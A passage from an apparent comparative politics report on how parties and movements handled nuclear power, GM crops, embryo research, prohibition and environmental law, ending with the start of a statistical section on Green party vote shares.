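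In Sweden's 1980 referendum, voters could choose between three proposals, all of which promised to end nuclear power eventually. The first would keep all twelve reactors running until renewable energy could replace them (WordDisk, *1980 Swedish nuclear power referendum*). The second added measures to save energy and protect people on low incomes. The third, which the Centre Party and the Communists supported, would have closed the existing reactors within ten years. The proposals received 18.9, 39.1 and 38.7 per cent of the vote respectively (All Our Yesterdays, *April 4 1979 Olof Palme u turns on nuclear referendum*, 2026). The second beat the third by only 0.4 points, but 58 per cent of voters chose one of the two proposals that allowed all twelve reactors.

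After the referendum, Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. Governments closed a few reactors but later abandoned the policy, and in 2009 even the Centre Party agreed with its coalition partners that new reactors could replace old ones. The referendum had let voters vote on nuclear power separately from other issues, but the parties had written the options, and none explicitly called for Sweden to keep nuclear power permanently.

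### The West German Greens

The first opponents of nuclear power in West Germany were people who lived near the sites. Several hundred of them occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in early 1975, and thousands returned after the police cleared it. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, every party kept nuclear power out of the 1976 federal election campaign because the parties already recognised that it was a cross-cutting issue. Soon after the election, police sealed off a site at Brokdorf while a company moved in its equipment overnight, and the protests that followed escalated almost into a battle. State branches of the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), who governed together at federal level, began to adopt anti-nuclear platforms.

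Opponents could also use the courts. A 1976 law allowed a reactor only if its builders had taken every precaution that science and technology made possible, and judges had to decide what this vague standard required. In 1977 courts suspended construction at several sites, and in the Brokdorf case the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted each other about it. These victories were mostly temporary, but they were expensive for the industry. Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the delays and changes in safety rules. The government also made new licences conditional on a workable plan for waste. It issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

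The building programme stalled before its opponents had a national party. The Greens became one only in 1980 and entered the federal parliament in 1983. But local Green lists had already put pressure on the SPD and FDP. Over one ten-month period, they changed the outcome of several elections despite winning few votes.

Once the Greens had formed, they kept nuclear power on the political agenda between accidents. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the SPD, by then in opposition, resolved to end nuclear power within ten years. It had to wait until 1998 to govern with the Greens, and their coalition settled on closing the reactors gradually over 21 years. openDemocracy reports that activists condemned the compromise but found it much harder to get people to protest. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats had long supported the industry, and her government had just extended the reactors' lives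 when the Fukushima accident of 2011 led it to make the final decision to close them. *Atomkraft Nein Danke* explains this decision as the result of four decades of struggle between two advocacy coalitions rather than an impulsive response to one disaster. The last German reactors closed in 2023.

### France and its missing governing party

France had a large anti-nuclear movement before West Germany did. In 1971 about 15,000 people rallied against a planned plant, and French protesters later helped occupy Wyhl. In July 1977 at least 40,000 people marched on the fast-breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. The demonstration ended in violence, and the movement lost much of its credibility as a result.

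The French anti-nuclear movement's best hope of an ally in government was the Socialist Party, which supported it while in opposition. But the Socialists disagreed among themselves about nuclear power and were more comfortable arguing about who should own the industry and profit from it, which turned the issue into an ordinary dispute between left and right. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, his government cancelled a fiercely contested plant at Plogoff in Brittany but continued the rest of the programme almost unchanged. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* describes how opponents then largely gave up. They had few other options, because French courts could usually examine only whether officials had followed the correct licensing procedure, and the two-round electoral system kept the Greens out of the National Assembly until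 1997.

Chernobyl allows an unusually good comparison because several countries faced the same event. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported in one national newspaper in each of France, West Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and found a spectacular increase only in West Germany. In the first weeks, nobody could reliably say which of these countries the radiation had affected most. The French authorities assured people that there was no danger, and no major party contradicted them. The West German federal government said much the same, but state and local governments closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables. In the Netherlands, where an election was weeks away, the government postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters little to oppose.

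The comparison is imperfect because 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a reprocessing plant less than a month before the accident. Still, it suggests that a disaster is not enough to politicise a technology, and that it matters a great deal whether somebody in office is already prepared to disagree.

### Kitschelt's political openings

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, offers the best-known explanation for why anti-nuclear movements fared differently across countries. A *political opportunity structure* is the set of institutions and alignments that makes it easier or harder for outsiders to change policy. Kitschelt distinguishes how open a political system is to new demands from how strong the state is, meaning how well it can carry out its decisions. He classifies Sweden as open and strong, the United States as open and weak, France as closed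 and strong, and West Germany as closed and weak. Kitschelt expects movements to work through parties and hearings in open systems and to turn to confrontation in closed ones. A weak state has difficulty carrying out its programme, so even a movement that the government ignores may be able to obstruct it.

France and West Germany both fit Kitschelt's theory well. West German protesters who were shut out by the parties fought on building sites and in court, and then founded their own party. In Sweden an existing party took up the cause, as the theory predicts for an open system, but a strong state that listened to the movement should also have changed course. Sweden seemed to be doing so when Kitschelt wrote, because it was officially committed to closing its reactors. But all twelve reactors went into operation, and most were still running long after 2010.

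Kitschelt's explanation also does not account well for the timing of these shifts. Institutions change slowly, yet the French Socialists went back on their promises within months of taking office, and the SPD turned against nuclear power over about a decade. Whether a party was in government seems to explain more. In earlier work that Kolb quotes, Kitschelt observed that governing parties tended to be more favourable to nuclear power than opposition parties.

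Kolb tested the theory on 18 countries, using developments before Chernobyl. He measured a movement's success by the share of planned reactors that its country either never built or shut down for political reasons. Institutional openness had no significant relationship with success across all 18 countries, but it did have one in the 14 that already had nuclear programmes when the movement emerged. Movement strength alone made no significant difference in either group. The best predictor in both was conflict among political elites, which Kolb defines as controversy about nuclear energy between and within parties.

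Kolb and Kitschelt mean different things by openness, so this doesn't quite refute Kitschelt. Kolb counts federalism and strong courts as openness, whereas Kitschelt treats them as making a state weak at carrying out policy. As a result, Kolb's index ranks West Germany among the most open countries while Kitschelt classes it as closed, and their ratings of Sweden are nearly the reverse. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of the American, French and West German movements, had already concluded that the concept was too simple.

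The result for party conflict is more useful, but it rests on only 18 countries, and several of Kolb's explanatory factors are correlated. Countries with divided parties also tended to have a hostile public and no reactors yet. Protest may also have caused the party divisions.

Scholars usually overlook Ireland and Austria, where the link between party competition and nuclear policy is easier to see. In Ireland, the main opposition party, Fine Gael, announced in May 1980 that it was no longer committed to nuclear power, and the government postponed its only planned plant that same month. In Austria, the Social Democratic government held a referendum in 1978 on a finished reactor at Zwentendorf and expected to win. Leaders of the conservative opposition campaigned for a No, although their party was officially neutral, and No won by 50.47 to 49.53 per cent. In both countries, it was enough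 that a large rival party saw an advantage in disagreeing at the right moment, without any party having to put nuclear power first for years.

Public hostility may have contributed to these decisions, or people may have turned against nuclear power after their governments gave up on it. Koopmans and Duyvendak lean towards the second explanation. They compare nuclear power's planned and actual share of electricity with public opinion, measured as the percentage of people who found its risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile.

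| Country | Share planned in 1974 (%) | Share in 1988 (%) | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68 | 70 | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50 | 66 | 12 | 6 |
| Switzerland* | 44 | 37 | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47 | 34 | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 19 | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43 | 5 | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43 | 0 | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23 | 0 | −3 | 49 |

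*The Swiss leads come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

In 1978 the French were slightly more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes. In 1987 the French public narrowly approved of the country's reactors, while in Denmark, which had none, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by 49 percentage points. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stop regarding something as a problem once they see no chance of changing it.

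Denmark is an awkward example, however. Kolb recounts that its prime minister shelved the nuclear plan in 1976 after learning from polls that the public strongly opposed it, which suggests that public hostility came first. Two surveys nine years apart can't show which came first, particularly since the Chernobyl accident happened between them. Influence probably ran both ways. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison of western Europe, finds that neither critical opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to produce anti-nuclear policy.

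### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops met much less resistance from American governments than from European ones, and political parties played only a modest part in either place. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate biotechnology under existing laws, through the agencies that already dealt with food, farming and pesticides. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most GM foods like other foods and not require special labels. Congress therefore had no new biotechnology law to debate, and presidents of both parties supported the industry.

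The European Community chose differently in 1990, when it made every GM organism go through a special approval process in which national governments had a vote. This process became important once the first large shipments of American GM soya arrived in late 1996. Earlier that year, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and consumer groups campaigned against the new crops. The crops' main advantage was to help farmers control weeds and insects, so they offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

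British supermarkets moved faster than legislators on GM food. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its larger competitors followed within about a year. Retailers could switch suppliers at little cost and had good reason to fear being the last to do so. Meanwhile, Tony Blair's Labour government continued to support the technology, while the Conservative opposition called for a delay in planting.

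In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations of GM crops and foods until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved none between late 1998 and 2004. Green parties had some influence, as they sat in several national governments and France's environment minister, Dominique Voynet, was a Green. But Denmark and Greece had no Greens in government, and Austria had banned a GM maize in 1997 under a coalition of Social Democrats and conservatives. Some 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering that year. Austria had not yet found a case of BSE, so the beef scandal can't fully explain the opposition either.

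European restrictions on genetically modified crops outlasted the moratorium. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but a 2015 law allowed national governments to ban cultivation on their own territory, and most did. In the United States, opponents tried to bypass both parties with a 2012 California ballot measure requiring labels on genetically modified food. Voters rejected it by 51.4 to 48.6 per cent after food and seed companies outspent its supporters several times over. Vermont passed a labelling law two years later, but in 2016 members of both parties in Congress voted to preempt state labelling laws, replacing them with a weaker national standard.

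American opponents therefore lacked both a party and an official body that could easily block the crops. European opponents did not need a party that gave the issue priority, because they had national vetoes and nervous retailers. It probably also helped that few European farmers had begun to grow the crops, so governments had little to lose by restricting them. American farmers had adopted the crops rapidly and expected to export them. Kolb gives a similar reason for the early success of the Danish and Irish anti-nuclear movements, which faced governments that had not yet spent much on reactors.

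### Embryo research and the religious–secular divide

People objected to embryo research more on ethical grounds than from fear of accidents. Some countries already had parties that represented such ethical objections, but Britain did not. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should permit. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old. Opponents of abortion in Parliament wanted a ban, and in 1985 a bill to impose one won its first main vote by 238 to 66 but ran out of time. By 1990 scientists and patients had organised a campaign in favour of research, and the House of Commons supported it by 364 to 193. MPs voted without instructions from their parties. The resulting law set up a public authority to license clinics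 and laboratories.

Engeli, Green-Pedersen and Larsen (2012), the editors of *Morality Politics in Western Europe*, compare how countries dealt with assisted reproduction, abortion and similar issues. They argue, according to Thomson's *Book Review* (2013), that such issues cause major conflict only where religious and secular parties already oppose each other. *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, by Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen, calls these countries the religious world and the rest the secular world. In the religious world, questions about embryos become part of the existing conflict between parties, whereas in the secular world they seem to be matters for doctors, ethics committees and individual consciences. Denmark is the clearest example of the secular world, and the chapter about it is subtitled "Policies Without Politics".

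Secular parties, as well as religious ones, can start conflicts over embryo research. A Christian Democratic party that wants votes from people who rarely go to church has reason to avoid the subject, and its secular opponents have reason to raise it. *Morality Politics in a Secular Age* (2019) argues that such issues become politicised because parties compete over wedge issues. Spain's Socialist government passed a permissive law on assisted reproduction in 1988, and conservative members of parliament challenged it in the Constitutional Court. In the Netherlands, Christian Democrats sat in every government until 1994. A coalition without them passed the embryo law of 2002, which permitted research on embryos left over from IVF.

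The United States has no Christian Democratic party, but in their book Engeli and colleagues place it in the religious world because religious voters have moved towards the Republicans. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001 and later vetoed a bill to expand it. Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. Although the science was new, both parties could fit it into their decades-old dispute about abortion.

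Germany is harder to explain. It has a large Christian Democratic party and one of Europe's strictest embryo laws, but in 2002 its parliament decided on stem cell imports in a free vote, on motions that members of several parties had drafted together. Hurka (2018) argues that the theory would explain much more if it also accounted for whether an issue is handled in party politics or in parliament. The division may also be weakening. *Toward electoral irrelevance of moral traditionalism* finds that the effect of traditional moral views on voting for religious and conservative parties declined between 1981 and 2017, especially in the most secular countries.

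The theory concerns how much parties fight over a technology, not how well a country regulates it. British parties mostly stayed out of the argument about embryo research, yet Britain still passed a detailed law and created a regulator with the power to refuse licences.

### Technologies that no party noticed

A single case can disprove a claim that something is always necessary or always enough. Britain's embryo law shows that regulation doesn't require a party to take up the issue, and France's experience shows that a large movement may achieve very little. Cases also reveal motives and the order of events, which statistics miss. For example, the Swedish Liberals stayed silent for tactical reasons in 1976. Cases can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens, because scholars tend to choose cases in which something happened.

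The choice of countries can change a study's findings. Kolb's result on institutional openness depends on whether Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway are in the sample. Most earlier comparisons of anti-nuclear movements covered four countries or fewer, nearly always drawn from France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. Kolb's larger sample still leaves out eight countries because he could find no good studies of them in English, and such studies are less likely to exist for countries where nobody fought over nuclear power.

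Studying only the risks that parties have taken up can be misleading. Suppose 100 technologies pose a serious risk, parties take up 10 of them, and 8 of those 10 had a frightening accident first. A scholar who studied only these 10 would conclude that accidents bring risks into party politics. But if 72 of the 90 neglected technologies had also had accidents, the accident rate would be 80 per cent in both groups, and accidents would not explain why parties took up some risks and neglected others.

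*The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by the political scientist Matthew Crenson, asks why many American cities with filthy air never argued about it. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, while East Chicago had several large employers. U.S. Steel hardly needed to say anything, because people in Gary expected it to object and held back. Using interviews from a larger group of cities, Crenson found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where local industry had a reputation for power.

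This gives some support to Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecisions, but it would not fully satisfy a critic like Debnam, since people in Gary may simply have cared more about their jobs than about the smoke. Neglect may also have causes other than industry's power. *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski, 2025) asks why, of two heavily industrial states, New Jersey built a strong system of control after the Second World War while Ohio, a pioneer, fell behind. Szymanski's answer gives an important role to the institutions each state had inherited.

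Crenson could identify dirty air without looking at politics first, and then see which cities had ignored it. A study of technology risks could similarly take an old list of hazards, such as one drawn up by a government's scientific advisers, and follow every entry, including those that no politician ever mentioned. This would be harder to do well, because if a technology has not yet hurt anybody, the researcher has only experts' estimates of the danger, rather than something observable like soot.

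## Case histories of single-issue movements: temperance and environmentalism

Opponents of nuclear power founded a party in West Germany, and in Sweden an established party took up their cause. American campaigners against alcohol also founded a party, but they achieved much more by threatening to vote out politicians in both major parties. American environmentalists began with allies in both major parties, but eventually nearly all their allies were in one.

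### Three routes for a movement

A movement that wants a new law can found its own party. Its members then decide what the party says, and no larger ally can trade the cause away. Under plurality voting, though, such a party wins few seats and may take votes from whichever large party is closer to its position.

A movement can also stay outside the parties and reward or punish individual candidates based only on their position on its issue. This requires supporters who will switch their votes over the issue, not just agree with the movement.

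A movement can also become a lasting part of one party. It acts as a policy demander, helping to choose nominees and supplying money and volunteers, and it supports the party's other groups in return. It gains a say in what the party does in office, but politicians in the rival party soon have little reason to listen to it.

### The Prohibition Party

Temperance campaigners founded the Prohibition Party in 1869. Both major American parties then contained many supporters of a ban on alcohol, known as drys, and many opponents, known as wets. Republicans were more likely to be drys, but *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) treats liquor as a prominent example of an issue that stayed on the agenda for decades while cutting across party lines.

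The Prohibition Party never won much more than 2 per cent of the vote in a presidential election. It did once have a large effect, though probably the opposite of what it wanted. In 1884 its candidate, John St. John, a former Republican governor of Kansas, took about 25,000 votes in New York. The Republican James Blaine lost the state by little more than 1,000 votes, and would have become president had he won it. If most of St. John's supporters would otherwise have voted Republican, their votes gave the presidency to the Democrats, who were more opposed to prohibition than the Republicans were.

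Having a party also divided the movement. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union supported the Prohibition Party in the 1880s, and in 1890 members who objected formed a separate, non-partisan union. In 1896 the party itself split over whether to campaign only on alcohol or also take positions on issues such as the currency. A party that says nothing about the economy looks unfit to govern, but each position it adds can drive away people who joined to oppose alcohol. The Prohibition Party still exists but has no seats in Congress or any state legislature.

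### How the Anti-Saloon League chose candidates

Campaigners in Oberlin, Ohio, founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893, and it became a national organisation two years later. It worked largely through Protestant churches. A League speaker would take over a Sunday service, ask the congregation to pledge a small monthly sum, and collect names. This gave the League a steady income and a list of voters it could reach before an election.

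The League then picked a demand that a legislature might grant. In the early years this was often local option, a law that let the voters of a town or county close their saloons. League officials asked candidates how they would vote on it, and did not care which party a candidate belonged to, what he thought about tariffs, or whether he drank. If only one candidate would vote dry, the League told its supporters to vote for him. It then tracked and published his votes, and used them to decide whether to support or oppose him at the next election.

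In 1905, the Anti-Saloon League helped defeat Myron Herrick, the Republican governor of Ohio, after he insisted on weakening a local option bill. Wayne Wheeler, the League's leader in the state, organised its supporters behind the dry Democratic candidate, John Pattison. Pattison won by more than 40,000 votes, although Herrick had won by over 100,000 two years earlier and Republicans kept most of the other statewide offices. Herrick's links to the party boss of Cincinnati had also hurt him, but other politicians noticed the League's role in his defeat.

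Once enough towns, counties and states had gone dry, the League sought a federal constitutional amendment. In 1914 a prohibition amendment won a majority in the House of Representatives, 197 to 190, but fell short of the two-thirds it needed. The League spent the 1916 elections trying to win the missing votes, and in December 1917 the House passed an amendment by 282 to 128. Democrats supported it by 141 to 64 and Republicans by 137 to 62, about 69 per cent of the votes cast in each party. The states ratified it in January 1919 as the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks.

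The Anti-Saloon League changed the constitution within 26 years of its founding, while the Prohibition Party had achieved almost nothing through elections in 50 years. The League was also lucky, because a federal income tax introduced in 1913 made the government less dependent on taxing liquor, and the war with Germany discredited the brewers, many of whom were of German descent. The same methods probably would not have produced a two-thirds majority in Congress in peacetime.

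### Why Prohibition did not last

Many legislators had voted with the League to avoid trouble rather than out of conviction. They did not want to pay for a large force of federal agents, and Congress kept the enforcement budget small. The League's own leaders also disagreed about strategy. Wheeler wanted tougher enforcement, while Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing house, thought education would achieve more. Wheeler died in 1927, and nobody with comparable influence replaced him.

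League leaders also gave up some of their neutrality. In 1928 the Democrats nominated a wet, Al Smith, for president, and prominent League figures campaigned against him. He lost, but many drys had tied themselves to Herbert Hoover's Republicans shortly before the Depression ruined that party's reputation. Meanwhile the wets adopted the League's method. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, founded in 1929, backed candidates of either party who would vote for repeal.

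The Depression gave politicians a new argument for legal alcohol, that it would bring jobs and tax revenue. In 1932 the Democrats promised repeal and won heavily. That election was also the first since 1912 to use a new distribution of House seats among the states. The new distribution reflected the growth of the cities, where wets were strongest. The Twenty-first Amendment ended national prohibition in December 1933.

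The backing of a large party might not have saved Prohibition, because about 73 per cent of voters in the state elections on repeal favoured ending it. But under the constitution, 13 of the 48 states could have blocked repeal. Prohibition's supporters had no large party willing to lose votes by organising that opposition, and only two states went against repeal.

### Environmental votes in Congress since 1970

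Modern environmental law also began with agreement between the parties. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 to 0, and only one member of the House voted against it. Three years later, the Senate first passed the Endangered Species Act by 92 to 0. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed both acts and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Karol notes that historians have seen this as opportunism, since environmentalists did not regard Nixon as a hero and he later criticised them. Even so, both parties evidently thought they had to respond to public concern.

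Members of Congress had some disagreements that don't show in the final votes. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group founded in 1970, scores each member from 0 to 100, based mainly on how often they vote the way it wants. Karol used these scores to track the parties' voting records from 1969 to 2016. In the first Congress that LCV rated, most members had mixed records. Democrats scored higher on average, but many southern and western Democrats voted against LCV's position, and quite a few north-eastern Republicans voted with it.

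The gap between the parties then widened gradually over more than four decades. In 2017, Republican senators averaged 1 and Democratic senators 93, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*. In LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard* for 2025, Democratic leaders averaged 97 in the Senate and 99 in the House, while Republican leaders averaged 2 in the Senate and 0 in the House.

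LCV's scores somewhat exaggerate the conflict, because the group normally leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agreed and now also scores votes on subjects such as voting rights and the president's nominees, which divide the parties for other reasons. But Karol also found a growing divide among voters. On a seven-point scale between protecting jobs and protecting the environment, being a Democrat was associated with a position 0.39 points greener in 1996 and 0.83 points greener in 2016, after controlling for age, education and sex.

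An obvious explanation is that the parties came to represent different places. Conservative white southerners moved to the Republican Party, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the environment, and their move made the oil states Republican.

| Members of Congress and their constituencies | Republicans, 1971–72 | Republicans, 2015–16 | Democrats, 1971–72 | Democrats, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
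| Members from the South (%) | 16.2 | 44.6 | 35.2 | 17.4 |
| Employment in energy and mining (%) | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Employment in farming (%) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Karol tests this explanation by looking at states with one senator from each party, where both senators represent the same people. If geography were the main cause, their scores should have stayed fairly close. Instead, the gap between them grew about as much as the gap in the Senate as a whole, and in a few Congresses it was wider.

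Legislators' personal characteristics also came to matter less. In the early 1970s, members who were younger, better educated or female supported environmentalists more, and surveys have long found the same pattern among voters. By 2015–16 most of these traits no longer predicted support in Congress, although age and education still predicted voters' opinions. Karol suspects that some members now vote against their own beliefs. Parties may also attract candidates with purer views than they used to.

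Karol attributes much of the divide to the groups that each party has to please. Environmentalists repeatedly clashed with business and farm lobbies that were already close to the Republicans, so Democrats could adopt their demands more easily. In 1976 the League of Conservation Voters called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and Gerald Ford "hopeless", but made no formal endorsement. It endorsed Carter in 1980 against Ronald Reagan, who had sided with western opponents of federal land rules, and has endorsed every Democratic nominee since. Oil and gas producers also shifted, giving 62 per cent of their donations to Republicans in 1990 and a far larger share by 2016. These figures begin when the divide was already well under way, so they can't show what started it. Karol describes a cycle in which politicians' positions attract groups, and the groups then give politicians more reason to hold those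 positions.

### What environmentalists gained and lost

Unlike prohibitionists, environmentalists gained a major party that would try again after a defeat. In 2009 a Democratic House narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but it died in the Senate. In 2022 the Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, without a single Republican vote.

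A law that one party passes alone is easy for the other party to undo. The Senate approved the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. In 2025 it approved a Republican budget law by the same margin, again with the vice-president's vote, and that law removed much of the first law's support for clean energy. Few Republicans remained who might have objected. Karol recounts that in 2005 about 25 House Republicans forced their leaders to drop a plan for oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. In 2017 only 12 objected to a similar plan, and it passed.

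Environmentalists also had to change some of their positions. *Red, Green, and Blue* (Karol, 2019) describes a movement that had long been unwelcoming to minorities, but its need to cooperate with other groups close to the Democrats led it to embrace immigration reform. Environmentalists sided with unions on trade and joined civil rights groups in fights over judges. Many of them may consider these changes improvements, but the changes give conservatives who care about wildlife another reason to stay away.

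A group inside a party has trouble threatening to leave. American unions were furious with Bill Clinton over a free-trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, but they supported him in 1996 because the alternative was worse. Karol points out that politicians can therefore disappoint their allies, as long as the other party is somewhat further from what those allies want. By the same logic, Republicans could move a long way on climate without losing the oil companies, if public concern ever made it worthwhile. Their 2008 presidential nominee, John McCain, supported a cap on emissions, but he and his colleagues dropped the idea in the next Congress.

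Environmentalists may not have been able to avoid taking sides. When the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) made its first presidential endorsement, the Republican nominee, Ronald Reagan, was already hostile to much of what it wanted. Staying neutral might have kept a few more Republican allies, but it would also have meant treating Carter and Reagan as equally good.

### Influence without a party

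Much environmental policy comes from people few voters have heard of. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith first published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 to try to explain how such people get their policies adopted. Sabatier and Christopher Weible present a later version in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007).

The framework starts from the idea that policy is too complicated for anyone to influence without specialising. The specialists in one subject and place, such as water policy in California, form a *policy subsystem*. It includes legislators, officials and lobbyists, but also researchers and journalists. They hold beliefs at three levels:

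- Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as liberty against equality, and people form them largely in childhood.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to the whole subject. A person may believe, for instance, that government rather than the market should control pollution.
- Secondary beliefs are about details, such as how strict one rule should be or what causes the problem in one city.

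An *advocacy coalition* is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work to some degree. A policy subsystem usually has two to five coalitions. Members trust each other and tend to see their opponents as more wicked and powerful than they are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". A coalition can win without any party if it has money, useful information, public sympathy or allies with legal authority.

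Policy changes in two main ways. *Policy-oriented learning* happens when experience or new research changes people's minds. It may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. Larger changes need a shock, such as a recession, a change of government or a disaster, which can shift resources from the dominant coalition to its rivals, but somebody still has to make use of it. The 2007 version also allows for shocks from inside the subsystem, such as an oil spill, and for negotiated agreements between coalitions tired of fighting.

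American control of car pollution is a good example. In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) examined its history from 1963 to 1989. They treated it as a subsystem separate from the rest of air pollution because it had its own part of the Clean Air Act, its own units in the EPA and California's Air Resources Board, and largely its own researchers and industry groups.

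In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in California, showed that sunlight turned the gases from cars and refineries into Los Angeles smog. The oil industry paid for research that disputed this. In the framework's terms, Haagen-Smit supplied one coalition with information. He later gave it legal authority as well, when Governor Reagan appointed him to chair California's new Air Resources Board. A 1967 federal law let California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country, so the coalition could win there even when it was losing in Washington.

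In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent within roughly five years. The companies said this was impossible. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, arrived in 1975. After several postponements, new cars met the standards for carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the early 1980s. This looks like learning about secondary beliefs. The two sides still disagreed about how far government should dictate to industry, but they had better evidence about what engineers could do and how quickly. Sabatier and Weible single out one shock, the Iranian revolution of 1979, which they connect to an oil embargo and Reagan's election as president.

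The coalitions did not match the parties. The main opponents in the House during the 1980s were both Democrats. John Dingell, who represented the Detroit area, defended the carmakers, while Henry Waxman of Los Angeles wanted stricter rules. Most of this conflict would therefore not have been visible in party programmes.

The framework has weaknesses. Edella Schlager objected that people with similar beliefs don't necessarily work together. Weible later asked participants in a Californian dispute over marine reserves whom they coordinated with, and found that they mostly coordinated with people who shared their beliefs. The claim that major change requires an outside shock is harder to test, because recessions, elections and swings in public opinion all count as shocks, and at least one occurs in almost every decade.

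The larger problem for this report is that the original framework tacitly assumed weak political parties, as Sabatier and Weible admit, because it grew out of American cases. They also cite Daniel Nohrstedt's study of Swedish nuclear policy after the Three Mile Island accident, which found that politicians gave up some policy core beliefs to win votes and keep their parties together. Even in the United States, specialists can lose control of a subject once the parties divide over it. In 2025, for example, Congress voted to cancel California's permission for some of its stricter vehicle standards, a use of congressional power that LCV considers illegal.

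### When parties accept movements

Daniel Schlozman's *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015) argues that a movement seeking to change the balance of power in American politics should join a party despite the drawbacks. Schlozman calls a movement that has become central to a party's coalition an *anchor*. Organised labour became an anchor for the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right became one for the Republicans after the 1970s. An anchor helps shape its party's views on large questions, whereas a pressure group works with both parties on its own narrow concerns.

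An alliance between a movement and a party is an exchange. In *How to Take Over a Political Party*, an interview by Engler and Engler, Schlozman says that movements offer votes, either from their own supporters or from people they can reach through their money and networks. A party has reason to accept if it expects to gain more voters than it loses and its existing allies can live with the movement's demands. Middle-ranking people with ties to both sides usually have to arrange the deal. The movement may also have to give up its more radical members or aims. In the late 1940s American labour pushed out its Communist-led unions, which had many of the best organisers. The Christian Right accepted second place behind economic conservatives.

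In return, the party does not abandon the movement as soon as protests die down. The drys lacked this protection. The Anti-Saloon League could offer plenty of votes, but a party that fully embraced it would have driven out its own wets, so both parties had reason to keep their distance. Environmentalists were easier for the Democrats to absorb, although Mark Engler suggests in the interview that they never quite became an anchor.

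Even an anchor may fail to get what it most wants. Unions have repeatedly failed to win serious reform of labour law, despite their alliance with the Democrats. The campaign for same-sex marriage did better without becoming an anchor, mainly by changing how people thought about gay couples. Schlozman concedes that he might have given that campaign the wrong advice.

A further objection is that any successful alliance looks natural afterwards. After labour and the Democrats have worked together for decades, it is easy to find reasons why they suited each other and to forget the other partners each might have had. Schlozman partly answers this by also studying movements that failed to become anchors, such as the Populists of the 1890s and the opponents of the Vietnam War. But if the only evidence that a movement's demands were acceptable is that a party accepted them, the theory does not explain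 why the alliance formed.

In 1971–72, it would have been hard to predict which party would take up environmentalism. The Democrats had more members of Congress from the South, represented constituencies with more energy and mining workers, and were the party of the car workers' union. A Republican president had also just proposed the EPA. But Democrats already had somewhat higher League of Conservation Voters scores and weaker ties to business. A careful observer could have made a reasonable case that either party would take up the issue, or that it would continue to divide both, as alcohol had.

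## Statistical studies of new and single-issue parties

Between 1970 and 2000, Germany's Greens won as much as 8.3 per cent of the vote in a national election. The Danish Greens never won more than 1.4 per cent, although *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe* (Meguid, 2009) describes Denmark as just as environmentally friendly as Germany. Comparing many elections helps show which differences between countries usually matter.

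### Where Green parties do well

*Fertile soil* (Grant and Tilley 2018) covers 347 national elections in 32 countries from 1970 to 2015. Green parties won 2.4 per cent of the vote on average, or 3.8 per cent excluding the 129 elections in which none stood. Grant and Tilley used a Tobit model, which does not treat those 129 cases as ordinary zeros because it assumes that conditions can be better or worse for a Green party even where nobody has founded one.

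They then estimated how much the Green vote would change if a country moved from one standard deviation below the average on some condition to one standard deviation above it.

| Condition | Change in the Green vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
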